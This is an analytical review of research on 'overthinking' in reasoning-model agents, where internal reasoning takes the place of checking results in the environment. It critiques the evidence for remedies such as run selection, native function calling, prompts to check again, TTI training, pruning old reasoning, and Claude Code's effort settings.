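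Thinking in the orchestrator raised scores on four of five benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 23.0% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require tools, and from 20.0% to 55.0% on AIME. On the fifth benchmark, the score fell from 4.5% to 4.0%. The average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1. On AIME the orchestrator stopped using tools, which was sensible because the problems are self-contained.

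Without thinking, the orchestrator often guessed an answer and stopped before checking it. In one case it kept requesting a video tool that did not exist until it ran out of turns. With thinking, it noticed the tool was missing and found another way. Here, too, reasoning helped the agent get information from its environment.

But Żywot and colleagues also found cases in which thinking made the result worse. The orchestrator sometimes worked out an answer entirely in its reasoning and never called the tool it needed, or concluded that a resource was inaccessible without trying to retrieve it. It also sometimes wrote search queries designed to confirm its existing assumptions. The researchers write that thinking "substitutes internal rationalization for external verification".

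These cases match the mechanism Cuadron and colleagues proposed more closely than any of the results from raising effort. An orchestrator that gives up on a resource without looking for it is disengaging prematurely because of a conclusion it reached by reasoning. However, the evidence is qualitative and comes from one family of small models. It shows that thinking can cause this kind of failure, but not how often. On four of the five benchmarks, thinking fixed more than it spoiled.

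## Attempts to reduce overthinking

Researchers have tried to reduce overthinking by choosing among several runs, changing how agents call tools, getting agents to act for longer, and removing old reasoning from their context. Simply making agents think less is not a promising remedy, because raising an agent's reasoning effort often helped it.

### Keeping the run with the lowest score

Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at low effort several times on each issue, had their judge score every run for overthinking, and kept the run with the lowest score. The table compares this method with a single run at low or high effort.

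| Method | Resolution rate | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scoring of two low-effort runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scoring of three low-effort runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One run at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The abstract reports a performance gain of almost 30% and a 43% cut in computing costs. Both figures are for the two-run method, but they use different baselines. The gain is over one low-effort run, which costs half as much as the two-run method. The saving is relative to the high-effort run, which still fixes slightly more issues. The conclusion puts the gain at 25% and doesn't explain the difference.

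With three runs, the method costs less and performs better than high effort. However, its lead of 1.2 percentage points is only six issues out of 500, which could easily be due to chance.

The stated costs are exact multiples of $400, so they apparently exclude the cost of the judge, which has to read every low-effort run. If o1 attempted all 500 issues each time, three runs would produce 1,500 trajectories, and scoring them at more than about 13 cents each would eliminate the $200 saving over high effort. The paper doesn't report the cost of scoring.

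The trial is more useful as evidence about overthinking, because it compares runs of the same model on the same issue. Picking one of two runs at random would fix about 21.0% of issues, so picking by score added 6.3 points. The choice matters only when one run succeeds and the other fails. If m is the share of issues where this happens, and q is the probability that the method then picks the successful run, the gain is

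(q − 0.5) · m

If each run succeeds 21.0% of the time, m is at most 42%, so q is at least 0.65. The score therefore identifies the successful run more often than a coin toss would.

But the score also penalizes runs in which the agent gives up or never applies a fix, and discarding those runs would help whether or not overthinking caused them. Cuadron and colleagues did not compare their score with a simpler rule, such as rejecting runs that produced no fix, or with a judge that picks the better fix. They acknowledge that the method mainly addresses symptoms, as the agent itself overthinks as much as before.

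### Native function calling

Cuadron and colleagues got a much larger gain by changing how o1 called its tools. In the basic setup, the model writes its tool calls as plain text, which the scaffold has to interpret. Native function calling uses a built-in, structured format instead. At high reasoning effort, the switch raised o1's resolution rate from 29.1% to 47.7% and lowered its average overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05.

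The researchers say this effectively mitigates overthinking. But even if their fitted line for reasoning models described cause and effect, a 1.38-point drop in the overthinking score would account for only about 11 of the 18.6 percentage points gained.

A simpler explanation is that structured calls prevent format errors. If the scaffold can't interpret a call, the agent loses a turn however well it has reasoned. Structured calls may also make an agent less likely to write several actions in one turn, which the judge is told to count against it. The new format could therefore have improved both numbers without one causing the other. Counts of malformed calls and of turns with several actions would help test this explanation, but Cuadron and colleagues report neither.

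On the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, native function calling raised o1's score only from 36% to 41%. "The Danger of Overthinking" concludes from this that function calling alone cannot explain the much larger gain in software repair. Less overthinking might explain the rest, but so might some problem specific to o1 and the text format in OpenHands.

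### Checking again before finishing

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) tested whether an agent should spend extra computation on thinking or on acting. The experiment used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service. The agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need only about six.

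Some reasoning clearly helped. The agent completed 14.76% of tasks when it only output actions, and 23.81% when it reasoned briefly before each action. It completed 23.33% with a more elaborate prompt that asked it to summarize, plan and verify at every step.

Shen and colleagues then compared three ways of spending more tokens:

- When the agent declared itself done, they prompted it to look at the page, think again, and either confirm its answer or continue the task.
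- At each step, they told it to wait and think further before acting.
- At each step, they sampled several possible actions and took the most common one.

Repeated prompts to check again raised the success rate to at least 28%. With equal computation, longer thinking and repeated sampling each raised it by less than 3 points. When each method was used only once, the rates were similar, at 26.14% for checking again, 24.81% for longer thinking and 25.03% for sampling. The test set is so small that a single task changes the rate by 1.6 points, so the evidence for checking again comes mostly from the results with larger budgets.

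The researchers attribute the improvement to the new information that the agent gains by acting. Longer thinking changed its next action only 15% of the time, usually by reordering subtasks. In one case of premature disengagement, the agent found the right address in an address book and stopped. When prompted at that point to check, it noticed that the task was to change the address, and did so.

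That timing makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the prompt asks for more thinking as well as more acting. The agent could also "check" its answer without looking at anything. When asked to reconsider a driving time of 30 minutes, it decided the figure seemed plausible and gave the same answer.

Checking again sometimes made results worse. Success fell on the map tasks, and repeated prompts led the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Overall performance began to decline at the largest budgets.

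### Training agents to take more steps

A prompt at the end of a task can't teach an agent when to explore and when to stop. Shen and colleagues therefore developed a training method called TTI, for "test-time interaction". The agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions from its successful attempts more likely. The maximum number of steps per attempt rises over the course of training. In the basic schedule, the limit in round i is

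hᵢ = min(10 · i, 30)

Fixed limits worked less well in early experiments. With a limit of 5 steps, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped too soon even when later given more steps. With a limit of 20 steps, it initially associated success with going back or clicking random links.

The main experiments used all 812 WebArena tasks and 427 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of real websites.

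| Training of Gemma 3 12B | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Rising limit (TTI) | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The fairest comparison for the rising limit is a fixed limit of 10, which it beat by 5.7 points on WebVoyager and 2.3 on WebArena. The rest of the improvement came from training the agent on its own successes. As the agent learned to take more steps, it wrote less reasoning at each one, so here training shifted the balance from thinking toward acting, and performance improved.

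More exploration didn't help everywhere. On GitHub, success fell from 54.8% without training to 45.2% with TTI, a difference of only about three tasks. The untrained model already handled the site's terms well, whereas the trained agent sometimes left to search Bing instead of using the site's own filters. Another task called for a repository created in 2022. The agent noted that the one it had found dated from 2021 but submitted it anyway. Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning at each step could reduce such failures.

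### Removing old reasoning

Cuadron and colleagues worried that accumulated reasoning could overshadow the real results in an agent's context. *SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test, using Qwen3-8B without further training on SWE-bench Verified. The model fixed 12.42% of issues when its context kept all its past reasoning, and 15.83% when each step's reasoning was removed before the next step. With thinking turned off, it fixed hardly any, despite taking 44 steps on average.

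Lian and colleagues attribute the gap to a known weakness of language models, which often overlook information in the middle of a long context. They also suspect Qwen3's original training plays a part, since a model that rarely saw its own old reasoning in training may handle it badly. Keeping everything also fills the context faster, and the experiment capped it at 65,536 tokens, so some runs may have hit the limit.

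None of this shows that old reasoning made the agent ignore feedback. The agent that kept its reasoning took 26 steps, compared with 16 for the one that discarded it, so it doesn't seem to have avoided interacting with the environment.

An agent that discards its reasoning has to work out the situation again at every step. SWE-AGILE is a compromise in which the agent writes detailed reasoning at each step, then a short digest of it, then an action. The context keeps every action and result, but detailed reasoning for only the last two to five steps. For older steps, it keeps only the digest of the reasoning.

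The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to work this way on about 2,200 successful trajectories, to which a larger model had later added detailed reasoning and digests. This raised the resolution rate to 21.45%, compared with 14.83% for training on the original trajectories, which had only brief thoughts. Reinforcement learning, with a bonus for successful runs that saved context, raised it further to 24.05%. These gains can't be credited to the digests alone, because the model also learned from better reasoning.

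Some newer models seem to do better when they keep their old reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, with the standard scaffold. With retained reasoning and compaction, which condenses older context, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI made both changes together, so the figures don't isolate the effect of retaining reasoning.

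A bug in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the bug affected some sessions between March 26 and April 10, 2026. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug deleted Claude's older reasoning on every turn. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive, and noticed odd tool choices. Anthropic explains that the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its earlier actions.

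### What developers advise

Users of current models can choose an agent's effort level, though they can't directly choose how much it relies on feedback. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* explains that this setting affects tool calls and written replies as well as thinking. At lower effort, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and combine operations. At higher effort, it may make more calls and explain its plan before acting. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026), who works on Claude Code, adds that effort influences how many files Claude reads and how much it verifies. She recommends raising effort if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests.

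Anthropic's most specific warning about neglecting the environment is that Claude Haiku 5.5, at low effort, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early in long agent prompts. In its guidance for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic warns of overthinking at the highest effort setting, "max", but only on some tasks, such as those that require structured output. For the newer Claude Fable 5.2, it recommends starting at high effort and says that gains above this level are uneven.

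OpenAI similarly warns in its guidance for GPT-5.5 that higher effort can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searching or worse output when a task has conflicting instructions, weak stopping criteria or open-ended access to tools. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* recommends the "xhigh" setting only when a user's own tests show a clear benefit.

Both companies use "overthinking" in the more usual sense of the word. An agent that searches too much is still seeking feedback, which is nearly the opposite of what Cuadron and colleagues describe.

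### A lower default in Claude Code

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort performed slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, calling it "the wrong tradeoff".

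*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 234,760 tool calls from a user's logs, which appear to show how less thinking changed the agent's behavior. Claude wrote the analysis, and benvanik published it. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit between January 30 and February 12, but 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

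Most of this decline came before the default was lowered, so the lower default can't explain it. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16. They were at 2.5 in the week the default changed and 1.7 two weeks later. The analysis estimates that the typical length of Claude's thinking had also fallen by about two-thirds by late February.

An earlier change fits this timing better. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in a Hacker News reply to the analysis that Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, on February 9 with the launch of Opus 4.6. That may have reduced both thinking and reading, but the model changed at the same time. The user also went from running at most three sessions at once in February to sometimes ten or more in early March.

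In the logs, Claude thought less and read fewer files over the same period, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. The logs end on April 1, six days before Anthropic restored the higher default, so they can't show whether Claude then went back to reading more files.
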